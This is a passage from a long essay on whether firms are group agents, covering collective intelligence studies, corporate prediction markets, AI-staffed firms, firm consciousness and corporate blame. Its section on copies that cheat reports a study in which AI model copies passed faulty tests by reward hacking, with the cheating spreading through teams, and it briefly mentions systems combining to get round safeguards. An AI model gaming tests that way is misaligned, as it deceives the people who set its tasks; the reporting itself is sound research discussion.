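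It would also help to know what happens when firms relax their controls. If a firm removed half its supervisors and output barely fell, its members would be cooperating for reasons of their own. A fall of a third would suggest that fear had motivated much of their effort. The Safelite figures are a rough version of this test for pay, since the same fitters produced about a fifth more once they were paid per windscreen. The comparison would be more informative across many firms, including ones where people stay for decades or own the business together.

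A firm's position can also change. Díaz‐Muñoz, Boddy and colleagues (2016) argue in *Contextual organismality* that many groups are organisms only under some conditions. Young honeybee queens fight to the death over a colony that will later be highly cooperative. Single-celled amoebas hunt separately while food is plentiful, then gather into a slug when they starve, and some die to form a stalk that lifts the others.

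Hardship may unite a firm in the same way if everyone expects to share in its recovery, but it can also divide a firm. Before the washing-machine maker announced the closure, workers at its four plants may have had much the same interest in selling more machines. Afterwards, the 600 workers at the oldest plant had little reason to care about next year's sales, and those at the other three had a reason to hope the closure would go ahead.

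## Whether a firm is more intelligent than the people in it

The washing-machine maker's managers and workers may want different things, but together they make washing machines, which none of them could do alone. Kuipers counted corporations as intelligent agents because they solve problems and decide how to reach their goals. Some people go further and call large corporations superintelligent, meaning far more intelligent than any human.

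The claim that a firm is more intelligent than the people in it could mean that it can do more than one person can, that it judges better than its best member, or that it pursues its goals more coherently than people pursue theirs. These claims need separate evidence. A removals company with forty vans can move more pianos in a day than any one person could, but that doesn't show that it has better judgment than its best employee.

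### Work that can be divided

Firms can do more than one person can. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could alone, partly because of the amount of work involved and partly because nobody lives long enough to master aerodynamics, metallurgy, engine design and safety law. Division of labour also frees people to think. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop, remarks that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt for his food.

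How much a firm gains depends on how much of the work people can do at the same time. Suppose that designing an airliner takes 20,000 years of one engineer's work that colleagues could share, plus four years of steps that must follow one another, since nobody can test a wing before someone has drawn it. With *n* engineers, the project takes

*T* = 4 + 20,000/*n*

years. That is six years with 10,000 engineers and 4.2 years with 100,000, but no number of engineers could finish in less than four. The formula also flatters large teams, because it leaves out the time they spend explaining their work to one another.

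AISafety.info, a website that introduces AI safety to newcomers, makes the same point using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence. A system could be superintelligent by thinking very fast, by combining a great many minds, or by having a higher quality of thought. The website argues that firms come close only to the collective kind, because no number of people could write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to discover general relativity.

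A commenter on this article on the forum LessWrong was more optimistic about firms. The commenter distinguished minds that merely work side by side from minds whose work someone has organised, and saw no reason why clever enough organisation could not add depth or even speed. Speed is less plausible than depth, because organising people better does not make any of them think faster, and some steps have to wait for others. As an example of depth, one team of engineers might find that a wing vibrates dangerously, a second might change its structure, and a third might rework the fuel tanks to fit. The final design would rest on a chain of reasoning that no one person had followed from end to end, but each step would be within some engineer's abilities. The ten thousand physicists would still have needed one person to have Einstein's idea, and others able to see that it was right.

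### Chess against a crowd

If a company the size of Microsoft had wanted to play the board game Go in 2010, when computers still played it badly, it could have picked the best player on its staff. But tens of thousands of colleagues would probably not have made that player much stronger, and the company would have lost to the world champion.

In 1999 Garry Kasparov played chess against "the World", more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries who voted on each move over the internet. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but he wrote that he had never put so much effort into any other game. Because he was not on the World's team, his win does not show that the team played worse than its own best member, and it may well have played better. People who doubt that groups think better than individuals often cite the game anyway.

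Later crowds have had mixed results. In May 2025, Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, drew against more than 143,000 people (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). The pieces started in a shuffled order, which makes memorised openings useless, and the crowd had advisers (The Week in Chess, *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves*). A year earlier, Viswanathan Anand had beaten a crowd of about 70,000 (Paul, *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*). Doubling the crowd may have had little to do with the better result. Chess programs are now stronger than any human, so a few voters who consulted one could have made more difference than 70,000 extra people.

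Crowds do better at forecasting, because people can average forecasts and their mistakes partly cancel out. How far they cancel depends on how similar the mistakes are. If *n* people each have a typical error of *σ*, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *ρ*, the typical error of their average is

*σ*√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

If 100 people each have a typical error of *σ* and their errors are unrelated, the typical error of their average estimate is a tenth of *σ*. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, it is 71% of *σ*, and adding more people hardly reduces it. An expert whose typical error is half of *σ* would therefore be less accurate than the first group's average but more accurate than the second's. Employees of one firm read the same reports and listen to the same executives, so they are likely to make similar mistakes.

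Chess moves cannot be averaged in this way. If 40% of voters want to attack on the left and 35% on the right, a compromise may be worse than either, and if they vote on each move, they may begin one plan and continue with another. Large decisions about a firm's direction seem more like chess than like sales forecasting. Sceptics say that firms usually plan worse than their cleverest employee and often worse than their chief executive. This could happen even when the chief executive is in charge, because she has to get a plan past the board and the heads of divisions, who may each insist on a change. However, the sceptics are relying on impressions, and nobody seems to have measured this.

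### Groups that do well at everything

Psychologists have tried to measure the intelligence of small groups directly. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is why researchers speak of general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, asked whether the same is true of groups. They tested each person's intelligence, then had 40 groups of three work together for up to five hours. The groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and negotiated over limited resources.

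Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor, calculated to capture as much as possible of what the results had in common, accounted for 43% of the variation between groups. In tests of individuals, the figure is usually between 30% and 50%. Each group then played draughts against a computer. The correlation between a group's score on the factor and how well it played was 0.52, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was only 0.18 for the members' average intelligence and 0.13 for the cleverest member's intelligence.

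A second study, of 152 groups with two to five members, gave similar results. The groups finished with an architectural design task, which 63 other people did alone. Intelligence predicted how well those individuals did, with a correlation of 0.33, but members' average intelligence did not clearly predict how well groups did. Groups scored higher on the general factor when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and when they shared the talking more evenly. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because women did better on the emotion-reading test.

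None of this shows that a group is cleverer than its members. The factor measures groups against other groups, so the best of the 40 groups might have done worse than its cleverest member working alone. If the factor is real, it supports the modest claim about emergence, that what a group can do depends on how its members work together.

Other researchers doubt that the collective intelligence factor is real. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and found that the factor explained little of the variation on many tasks. Some of the correlation between tasks may have come from low effort, since a group that isn't trying will do badly on all of them. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) published a reply, *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, then reviewed 19 samples. They found that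 Woolley and her co-authors had reproduced the factor every time they tried, but that all attempts by independent researchers had partly or completely failed. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect the relevant correlations reliably.

*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies, which had tested 1,356 groups with 5,279 members in all, and the combined results strongly supported the idea of a single general factor. The way a group collaborated predicted its score best, followed by members' individual skill and then by who was in the group. Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021) describes collaboration as about twice as important as skill.

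This is a lot of data, but it does not answer the complaint about independence. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, point out that Riedl and his co-authors pooled only their own studies, and that most of the work by other researchers disagrees with theirs. In Rowe, Hattie and Munro's own experiment, on 85 students in 29 groups, two factors fitted the data better than one. The original team has also revised its account. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, found that a general factor with three components under it, for memory, attention and reasoning, explains the pooled data better than the alternatives they tried.

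Members' intelligence probably matters more than the 2010 results suggest. Rowe and colleagues cite three earlier reviews in which members' intelligence had an average correlation of 0.28 with group performance, slightly higher than the 0.26 they calculated for the collective factor. It would be rash to draw conclusions about firms from either figure, because the groups had only two to six members, who usually worked together for an hour or two.

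### Betting on the firm's own plans

Prediction markets inside companies are a better test of whether firms use what their people know. Employees trade a security that pays, say, €1 if a product is ready by June and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 30 cents, the traders together think there is about a 30% chance that the product will be ready. Someone who knows the software is full of faults can profit by selling, without having to tell her manager.

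In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and the conglomerate Koch Industries. Ford's market forecast weekly sales with a mean squared error 25% lower than that of the experts Ford already employed, which means that its typical error was about 13% lower. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the result for Ford alone is only suggestive. But the markets at Google and Koch also did better than the expert opinions used to set them up.

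The markets had biases too. Traders at Google were too optimistic about the company's projects, and traders at Ford overestimated how much customers would like new features. At Google, members of a project's team and their friends made 10% of the trades and tended to bet on success. Long-serving engineers at headquarters were less optimistic than other traders and made more money. The errors at Google and in Ford's sales markets had disappeared by the end of the period, partly because better traders stayed and worse ones left.

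Google's executives had set a goal of hiring a senior manager for a new project, and missed it for six quarters in a row. The market had predicted the failures. One executive told a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing", and explained that they had now changed the plan and the kind of candidate they wanted. They met the goal that quarter. Employees had evidently known that something was wrong, and it took a betting market to make their doubts hard to ignore. (Cowgill had helped to set up the markets when he worked at Google, so he was not a neutral observer.)

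The blog post *corporate prediction markets aggregate* (2015) reports a comment by the economist Robin Hanson, a leading advocate of prediction markets, that whether they "worked" depends on what one means by the word, because the companies stopped using them. Few firms have adopted them, perhaps because accurate forecasts can embarrass managers who promised something else. The plant manager who exaggerates his savings, for example, would have good reason to oppose a market that forecasts them. The evidence from Ford and Google therefore suggests that a firm's members can together judge better than its official experts, but that firms often don't make use of this.

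### Whether firms pursue goals more coherently

A firm has some advantages over a person in sticking to a goal. It can write down a budget, employ auditors to check that people follow it, and replace a director who loses interest. But a group can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even when no member has circular preferences.

Suppose three directors must choose a site for a new plant. The first ranks Lisbon above Porto and Porto above Braga, the second ranks Porto above Braga and Braga above Lisbon, and the third ranks Braga above Lisbon and Lisbon above Porto. By two votes to one, the board prefers Porto to Braga, Lisbon to Porto, and Braga to Lisbon. If it starts with a site in Braga and pays €1 million each time it switches to a site it prefers, it will move to Porto, then to Lisbon, and then back to Braga, having spent €3 million for nothing. Economists call this a money pump. A real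 board would probably notice and stop, but stopping would mean overruling at least one of its majorities, as in the discursive dilemma.

Individuals also have inconsistent preferences, so this does not prove that firms are worse. But the evidence on real firms is discouraging. The retail chains that DellaVigna and Gentzkow studied seem to lose money by charging uniform prices that an outsider could improve with simple analysis. Firms also protect themselves less consistently than a single-minded agent would. Some fight hard to survive, while others lose customers for years because their executives are comfortable.

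Some of this inconsistency is good for everyone else. An executive may turn down a profitable but illegal scheme because she, unlike the firm, would go to prison. Tobacco companies went on selling a product that killed many of their customers, but their directors would surely have rejected a plan that made money by killing everyone, including themselves. A firm made of people rarely pursues profit when that goes against the personal interests of all of them.

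### Firms staffed by AI systems

These limits exist largely because firms consist of people. Genewein and colleagues suggest that many AI systems, each about as capable as a typical human, could form "fully automated corporations", and that these could be group agents in List and Pettit's sense. They reserve "superintelligence" for something more capable than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on one problem. By that definition no ordinary firm is superintelligent, because a system has to be more capable than roughly a large firm to qualify.

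The limit on speed would partly go. In the airliner example, suppose that three of the four years of unavoidable steps consist of thinking and one consists of waiting for physical tests. With 10,000 AI engineers who think ten times as fast as people, the project would take

1 + 3/10 + 2/10 = 1.5

years instead of six. Most of the remaining time is the tests, which Genewein and colleagues agree would not speed up in the same way. Work that happens entirely on computers has less of this problem. They mention an AI-assisted project that moved a program of about 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

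AI workers would also be easy to copy. A firm that needs another engineer has to find one and spend years teaching her its methods, and it loses much of her knowledge when she retires. It could copy a trained AI system along with its memory, run a thousand copies during a busy month and switch them off afterwards. The copies could share what they learn almost at once. In a firm of 10,000 people where each manager supervises ten others, a message from the factory floor passes through several levels of managers, who may soften it, before it reaches the chief executive. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every worker directly.

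Copying improves judgement less, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.9, averaging the forecasts of 100 copies leaves 95% of one copy's typical error, and averaging a million leaves about the same. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether near-identical systems can gain much from working together. They observe that today's AI teams benefit mainly from working in parallel, and that any specialisation is often superficial.

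Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from simulations and from trials with real AI systems on tasks such as software repair and legal review. Teams modelled on human committees and hierarchies often did worse than simpler arrangements, because information got lost at each handoff between systems and because systems that debated a question tended to share the same errors. Teams that worked from a common record did better. Liu calls such teams only a partial analogue of human organisations, since their members have no careers, loyalties or employment contracts.

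That difference weakens some objections to treating a firm as an agent. Moen argued that a group's stated beliefs often reflect its members' private schemes. An AI system with no salary or reputation to protect has less reason to scheme, so an automated firm's outputs might be a better guide to what it "believes". But the firm might also be a more obedient tool of its owner if its AI systems do whatever she tells them.

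### Copies that cheat

Copies of an AI model may not cooperate as the cells of one body do, even though they are just as alike. In the effort model, cells that fully share an interest work as hard as is best for the whole body. But likeness alone does not make cells cooperate. Selection favoured bodies whose cells worked for the whole, and copies of an AI model have no such history. Developers have usually trained a model to do well on the task it is given, which may not be what is best for a team.

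*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what happens when AI systems work in teams. Vaid gave the systems programming problems in which one of the code tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions told them not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. A system counted as cheating if its code passed the faulty test, for instance by returning the wrong answer that the test expected. The first 14 of the 17 experiments used copies of a single OpenAI model.

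When they worked alone, 7% of the copies cheated. In teams that shared a record of accepted and rejected work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In later rounds, 94% of the copies that saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

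Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop others from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 systems that then saw them also cheated. Warnings worked better when they came early. When a teammate had cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 copies cheated, but only 12 did after one warning from an honest teammate, and 2 did after two warnings. When the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

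Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 systems, in which each system could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Where honest members stayed silent, the proportion of members that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of systems with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These copies cheated even though they were alike, and their likeness probably helped the cheating spread, since whatever persuaded one copy was likely to persuade the next. They were working against the person who had set the task. Biologists find a somewhat different conflict inside bodies, where one part gains at another's expense. The copies may have taken the accepted cheat as permission. Vaid found some support for this, since adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. They may also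 have copied the cheat because it was their only example of code that passed. In either case, they resemble the Wells Fargo staff who opened false accounts to meet their targets.

The results also depend on the model and the task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 systems cheated. A firm could therefore staff itself with copies of a more reliable model, but every department would then share any weakness that model had. Mixing models might limit the damage. Jørgensen and colleagues point to a different danger, that individually harmless systems might combine their abilities to get round safeguards and carry out a cyberattack.

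### Whether firms would still need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, considers how automation might affect everyone outside the firm, even if no AI system rebels or seizes power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people in order to function. A firm has to offer wages people will accept and products they want to buy, whether or not its executives care about anyone's welfare. If AI systems did the work, firms would have less reason to keep workers content, and they might not need human customers either. The paper quotes a warning by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell that automated companies may prefer to deal with one another because it is quicker, and that eventually there may be enough of them to sustain an economy without people.

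*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios like this assume uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stopped before AI systems could replace most workers, firms would still need people. There is little sign of it stopping, however. A more serious objection is that needing people was never the main reason firms served them. Slave plantations depended completely on their workers and treated them terribly. A retired teacher does no work for the companies her pension fund owns shares in, but they pay her dividends because the law gives shareholders votes and a claim on the profits. A washing-machine maker would have the same duties to its shareholders after automating as it has now.

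The plantations show that being needed protects people only if they are also free to leave, which most employees are. The point about shareholders is stronger, but it does little for people who own no shares. It also depends on governments continuing to enforce property rights and tax profits for everyone's benefit. *Gradual Disempowerment* applies its argument to governments too, which have needed people as taxpayers and soldiers and might come to need them less. Laws can outlast the conditions that produced them, so governments may keep doing this even if they need people less. But people would still lose the power that comes from being needed, which does not depend on legal protection. OpenAI's employees used that power, not votes, to bring Altman back.

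## Whether a firm can have experiences, moral standing or blame of its own

A firm could have goals, and be better than any of its employees at reaching them, without feeling anything. Whether it feels anything, whether its interests count for their own sake, and whether it can deserve blame are three separate questions. A newborn feels pain and her interests count, but she cannot deserve blame. Christian List thinks that firms feel almost nothing and do not matter for their own sake, but that some of them can deserve blame.

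### Awareness and experience

In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2015) separates two meanings of "conscious", awareness and experience. Someone is aware of a fact if she has the information and can use or report it. Experience, or phenomenal consciousness, is what it is like to taste coffee or have a headache. List thinks firms literally have awareness. A firm is aware that steel will cost 8% more from March if its purchasing department has recorded the increase and its planners and spokespeople can use the record. He also finds a counterpart of sleep in a university that closes its offices for the holidays and responds only to an emergency, such as a scandal in the press.

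Philip Pettit denied in 2003 that groups have any collective consciousness, but defended a mild kind in a 2018 article, *Consciousness Incorporated*. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog post *Flavors of Group Consciousness* (2019) quotes Pettit's hope for something "sufficient to engage philosophical interest" but not too "challenging and mysterious". Schwitzgebel finds it unclear whether Pettit means that groups have experiences. If the mild kind is close to List's awareness, most firms have it, but that would not mean a firm could feel hurt when a plant closes.

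### Squid, insects and the United States

In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Schwitzgebel (2014) addresses materialists, who believe people are conscious because of how the matter in them is organised. Most materialists accept that rabbits are conscious. He argues that they should also accept that aliens who behave much as we do are conscious, however strange their bodies.

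Eric Schwitzgebel imagines intelligent squid whose brains are spread over a thousand tentacles. The tentacles can detach and hunt far apart while exchanging light signals, and the squid go on thinking as before. He also imagines visitors who look like woolly mammoths but have ten million insects in their heads and humps instead of neurons. They love Shakespeare, though no single insect knows anything about his work. A materialist who thinks both creatures are conscious cannot deny that the United States is conscious merely because it is in separate pieces or because its parts are animals.

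The United States also does the things that materialists usually think make brains special. It takes in information, pursues goals and monitors itself, for example by watching for asteroids and holding a census. Schwitzgebel concludes that if materialism is true, the United States probably has a stream of experience. He admits that this is bizarre, and says he may only have challenged materialists to find a plausible test for consciousness that rabbits and aliens would pass and the United States would fail.

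He ends by asking whether Exxon-Mobil is conscious too, and answers that he doesn't know. An oil company has most of the features he lists. It audits itself, watches its rivals and changes its plans when a well turns out to be dry. But it has far fewer people than a country, and his argument relies partly on quantity. There are about 300 million Americans, each with about 100 million light-sensitive cells in an eye. Since people made or arranged most of what Americans see, he counts one in 300 of these cells as a connection between people, which gives

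300 million × 100 million ÷ 300 = 10<sup>14</sup>.

This is roughly the number of connections between neurons in a human brain. The same calculation for a firm with 10,000 employees gives about 3 billion. A mouse has a little under 100 million neurons, so it would have nearly 100 billion connections if each neuron had 1,000, as in Schwitzgebel's figure for humans. The firm would need almost 300,000 employees to match the mouse. But if one in ten of the signals that reach employees' eyes at work came from colleagues, 10,000 employees would be enough. The comparison is not much help because its result depends so heavily on a guess about this share.

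About 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of a human brain. If each carried only one bit per second, where a bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, together they would carry 200 million bits per second. In 2019, linguists who studied 17 languages estimated that speakers convey about 39 bits per second. At that rate, if half the employees in a firm of 10,000 were talking at any moment, their speech would carry about 195,000 bits per second, or about a thousandth as much as the nerve fibres.

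The fibres connecting the brain's two halves are only roughly comparable to conversation between employees, because neighbouring fibres may carry similar signals and employees also exchange drawings and files. But the fibres seem to matter for having one mind. After surgeons cut them to treat severe epilepsy, some patients behave in experiments as if they had two minds, although researchers disagree about whether they do. If two half-brains need such a high-capacity connection to form one mind, conversation seems a poor way to join thousands of whole brains into one.

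The philosopher David Chalmers suggested to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing the idea, that the United States might lack consciousness because its abilities come mostly from the intelligence of individual people and only slightly from the connections between them. To show the appeal of this idea, Schwitzgebel imagines a mammoth steered by two tiny people chatting inside its hump. He thinks the United States is different because so many people exchange so much information. He also points out that subsystems do much of the processing in a rabbit's vision and pass on their results. His reply is weaker for firms, especially small ones, because a partnership of five architects is much more like the two people in the hump than like a country.

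### Measuring how well the parts are joined

List bases his answer on integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another and we cannot divide it into independent pieces. Tononi measures this integration with a quantity called Φ (phi), and List uses a simplified version by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

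Suppose a system consists of switches that are either on or off, and a rule determines each switch's next state from the present ones. Divide the switches into two groups, A and B. Keep A's present state fixed, set B's at random, and measure in bits how uncertain A's next state becomes. This quantity, averaged over A's possible states, is EI(B→A), and EI(A→B) is the same thing in the other direction. Then look for the division that makes

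[EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)] ÷ (number of switches in the smaller group)

as small as possible. Φ is the sum in the square brackets for that division.

If two switches each reverse their own state, neither affects the other and Φ is 0. If each copies the other, there is one bit of uncertainty in each direction and Φ is 2. Two such pairs side by side have a combined Φ of 0, because we can separate the pairs without losing anything. A thousand switches in a ring, each copying the one before it, also have a Φ of 2, because cutting the ring in half breaks only two links. By this measure, a thousand clerks in a ring who each pass a yes or a no to the next desk are no more integrated than two.

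The theory fits some facts about brains. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, but its parts work more independently and it seems to produce no consciousness. A magnetic pulse sent into the cortex produces a widespread, complicated response in someone who is awake, but a local or uniform one in someone who has lost consciousness.

But the theory is controversial, and in 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling it pseudoscience. Aaronson himself rejects it because a machine that only did one kind of mechanical calculation could have a very high Φ. This objection does little to weaken List's argument, which depends on a high Φ being necessary for consciousness, not on its being sufficient.

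List gives three reasons to expect a low Φ in a firm:

- Firms consist of fairly self-contained departments, much like the separate pairs of switches.
- Even in a close-knit part such as the board, replacing some directors with a random process would leave the others working in a fairly orderly way.
- Much of a firm's thinking happens inside people's heads rather than between them.

He concludes that a firm's Φ is above zero but far below that of a mouse's brain. This is an informed guess, since nobody has measured a firm's Φ.

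Tononi's theory also has a rule that would rule out conscious firms even if their Φ were fairly high. When one integrated system contains another, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious. An accountant's brain presumably has a higher Φ than the firm she works for, so she is conscious and the firm is not. Schwitzgebel thinks the rule has absurd consequences. In an election with enough questions on the ballot, the voters together might become more integrated than any one voter's brain. A single extra postal vote could then make every voter lose consciousness, although they would all behave as before. List can drop the rule because his three reasons do not depend on it.

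### Tennis partners and platoons

Kramer, in *What it might be like to be a group agent*, replies that List's reasons apply only to loosely connected groups. If one tennis doubles partner started moving at random, the other would have to cover the whole court and play quite differently. Soldiers in a platoon constantly tell one another where the enemy is. A firm's personnel and publicity departments can ignore each other most of the time, but Kramer thinks the firm's behavior as a whole draws on information from all its departments. Brain circuits also do much of their work separately before the brain combines the results.

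Kramer suggests that a group's experience would be brief and limited to what its task requires. A platoon might see and hear but have no sense of touch, and a firm would be unconscious while its employees were at home.

These examples show that some groups are more closely connected than List's board, but not that they are connected closely enough to have experiences of their own, since far more information passes within each tennis player's brain than between the two players. Kramer also counts only information relevant to the group's task, whereas Φ depends on the whole physical system, whatever its purpose.

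Kramer rejects the rule that only the most integrated level is conscious, since several people can each have a definite experience of the same scene. But those people are separate, and the rule is about minds inside other minds. It is also hard to see how experiences could combine. If one person sees only red and another only blue, a single mind that saw both colours would not have either experience unchanged. Kramer answers that the experiences could change when they become part of the group's experience while staying the same in each person. This is consistent, but it gives no reason to think that experiences combine this way in any actual firm.

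### People who know whom they work for

In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, Kammerer (2015) looks for a principle that would exclude the United States without excluding every creature with conscious parts. Roughly, he proposes that a whole is not conscious if it acts as though it were conscious only because some of its parts have conscious thoughts about it. This rules out the United States, which works only if officials, soldiers and voters think about it, but allows the mammoths to be conscious, because the insects inside them know nothing about mammoths.

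Replying in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel (2016) doubts that people think about the United States in the sense he has in mind, because they may mean the government or the land instead. This doubt is less serious for firms. The accountant who prepares the washing-machine maker's accounts knows whose accounts they are, and the firm could not file accounts or sign contracts if nobody in it knew it existed.

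He also invents a man named Leo, who monitors video from an ocean trench for a conscious group he has never heard of. Leo later learns about the group and becomes so depressed that he keeps working only because he doesn't want it to lose its view of the trench. His thought about the group is now necessary for his work. On one reading of Kammerer's principle, the group therefore stops seeing the trench until Leo cheers up, although the video and everything the group does with it are unchanged. This is a good objection to the exact wording of the principle, but it doesn't make firms any more likely to be conscious.

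Like Moen, Kammerer appeals to simplicity, arguing that we need not attribute experiences to a group if its members' thoughts already explain what it does. Schwitzgebel answers that group-level explanations are often simpler. For example, we can say that an army landed at a particular place because that gave it the clearest path to the capital, while listing every soldier's motives would take far longer. That is a reason to treat the army as an agent, but we also explain a chess computer's moves by its goals without supposing that it feels anything.

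No theory of consciousness is well enough established to rule out a conscious firm. But a firm is a weaker candidate than a country, because it has fewer people and its members clearly think about the firm. For now, it is reasonable to assume that only a firm's members have feelings, as Spencer assumed about societies.

### Rights that serve people

Even if a firm has no experiences, it may still have interests in a thin sense, since a fire at its main factory sets back its plans. Critics asked List and Pettit why firms should have fewer rights than people if both are agents in the same sense. List answers that moral standing does not come from being an agent.

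List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, proposes that something can matter for its own sake only if it is at least potentially capable of experience. He rejects limiting this status to human beings, because that would exclude animals, and extending it to every agent, because that would include the oil company BP and self-driving cars. He also rejects requiring the ability to make moral judgements, since some firms would meet that test and the great apes would not.

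On this view, a firm can have only derivative rights, which it holds because they serve someone else. A doctor's special rights at work are also derivative, since we grant them to benefit society. The washing-machine maker's right to own its factories is justified if it helps workers, customers, lenders and shareholders, and lawmakers can limit the right where it does not.

List applies this to *Citizens United*, the 2010 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled that the government may not restrict corporations' independent spending on elections. He argues that a corporation's legal personality cannot justify a right to such spending, and that defenders of the right would have to show that it serves people, which many dispute. They could argue that people use corporations to express their own opinions. This is the kind of argument List asks for, but it is more convincing for a campaign group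 than for an oil company whose shareholders bought their shares for the dividends.

On List's test, having goals is not enough for moral standing, and there is good reason to think he is right about firms. If goals were enough, winding up a firm would wrong it even if every worker, lender, customer and shareholder were better off as a result, which is hard to believe.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List treats firms as a special case of artificial intelligence. Firms and AI systems can both pursue goals and make important decisions without being human, so he thinks the rules for firms offer a model for AI. In his view, an AI system could have limited rights and legal personality, and could bear responsibility if it could make moral judgements and act on them. He would allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if their designers had given them this ability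 or someone had arranged to take on the liability.

He adds that if AI systems ever had experiences, which he considered very hypothetical when he wrote, they might deserve a stronger moral standing than firms have. A firm staffed by such systems would have workers whose interests counted, but that would not mean the firm's own interests did.

### When the blame does not add up

In March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the bridge had no light to show the captain that they were open. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, but the case failed because English law then required them to show that a senior individual was guilty.

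List takes this example from Pettit and calls it a responsibility gap. The blame that individuals deserve adds up to less than the harm seems to call for, and blaming the company could make up the difference. *Phenomenal consciousness, collective mentality, and collective moral responsibility*, by Baddorf (2016), describes a clearer case. In 1979, an Air New Zealand plane flew into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing everyone on board. The autopilot's route had changed and nobody had told the pilot. Airlines usually passed on such changes by word of mouth, and investigators found that no particular person had that job.

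List admits that a gap in responsibility does not prove that a firm can fill it. If an unforeseeable crush in a town centre injures people, perhaps nobody is to blame. A firm deserves blame only if it can make moral judgements and act on them, has access to the relevant information, and controls what it does. He thinks firms with suitable procedures can meet these conditions, and suggests that powerful firms should have to show that they do before they receive a licence to operate. Under that proposal, a ferry company too disorganised to meet the conditions would not have received a licence.

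List also argues that we cannot always divide a firm's blame among its members. If a board approves a dangerous plan by seven votes to two, each of the seven can truthfully say that it would have passed without her vote. This is a poor excuse, and List agrees that all seven would still count as contributors under a better test. His stronger case is a board that votes premise by premise, like Pettit's worker-owners, and may therefore adopt a plan that every director opposes.

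Such votes are probably rare, however. The more common problem is a bad system that many people built over the years, some of whom have left. Blaming the firm then gives its present managers a reason to repair a system they did not design.

Baddorf denies that a firm can be responsible in the fullest sense. He relies on the philosopher David Shoemaker, who distinguishes three kinds of responsibility by how we respond to someone. We may admire or despise her character, criticise her judgement, or be angry with her for how she treated us. Baddorf accepts that firms can be responsible in the first two ways. He argues that they cannot be accountable, Shoemaker's term for the third, because the purpose of such anger is to make the offender feel what it was like to be the victim. A firm without experiences cannot feel that, and Baddorf thinks it does not even have a mind.

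Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess reply that a firm can have something that works like guilt. After a disaster, its procedures might register that it had done wrong, prompt a sincere apology and change what it does next. Baddorf answers that guilt of this kind is not enough, because a gym teacher can shame a pupil into apologising to his teammates and playing better even though the pupil has done nothing morally wrong. He thinks victims also want the wrongdoer to understand their suffering by feeling some of it.

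Baddorf is probably right about that kind of anger. In June 2024, Boeing's chief executive, Dave Calhoun, apologised at a Senate hearing to relatives of people who had died in two crashes. Boeing itself could not feel sorry for them, though Calhoun could. But Baddorf allows for disapproval of firms and legal sanctions against them, so his argument does not show that prosecuting Boeing was a mistake.

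A more practical worry is that a fine leaves less money for shareholders, and perhaps for wages and investment. It falls partly on people who bought their shares after the scandal, but not on those who sold before it. An executive may also be glad to settle with the firm's money if that makes prosecutors less likely to pursue her.

### Boeing's admissions and who paid for them

Boeing's 737 MAX has software called MCAS, which pushes the plane's nose down when a sensor indicates that the nose is too high. Faulty readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

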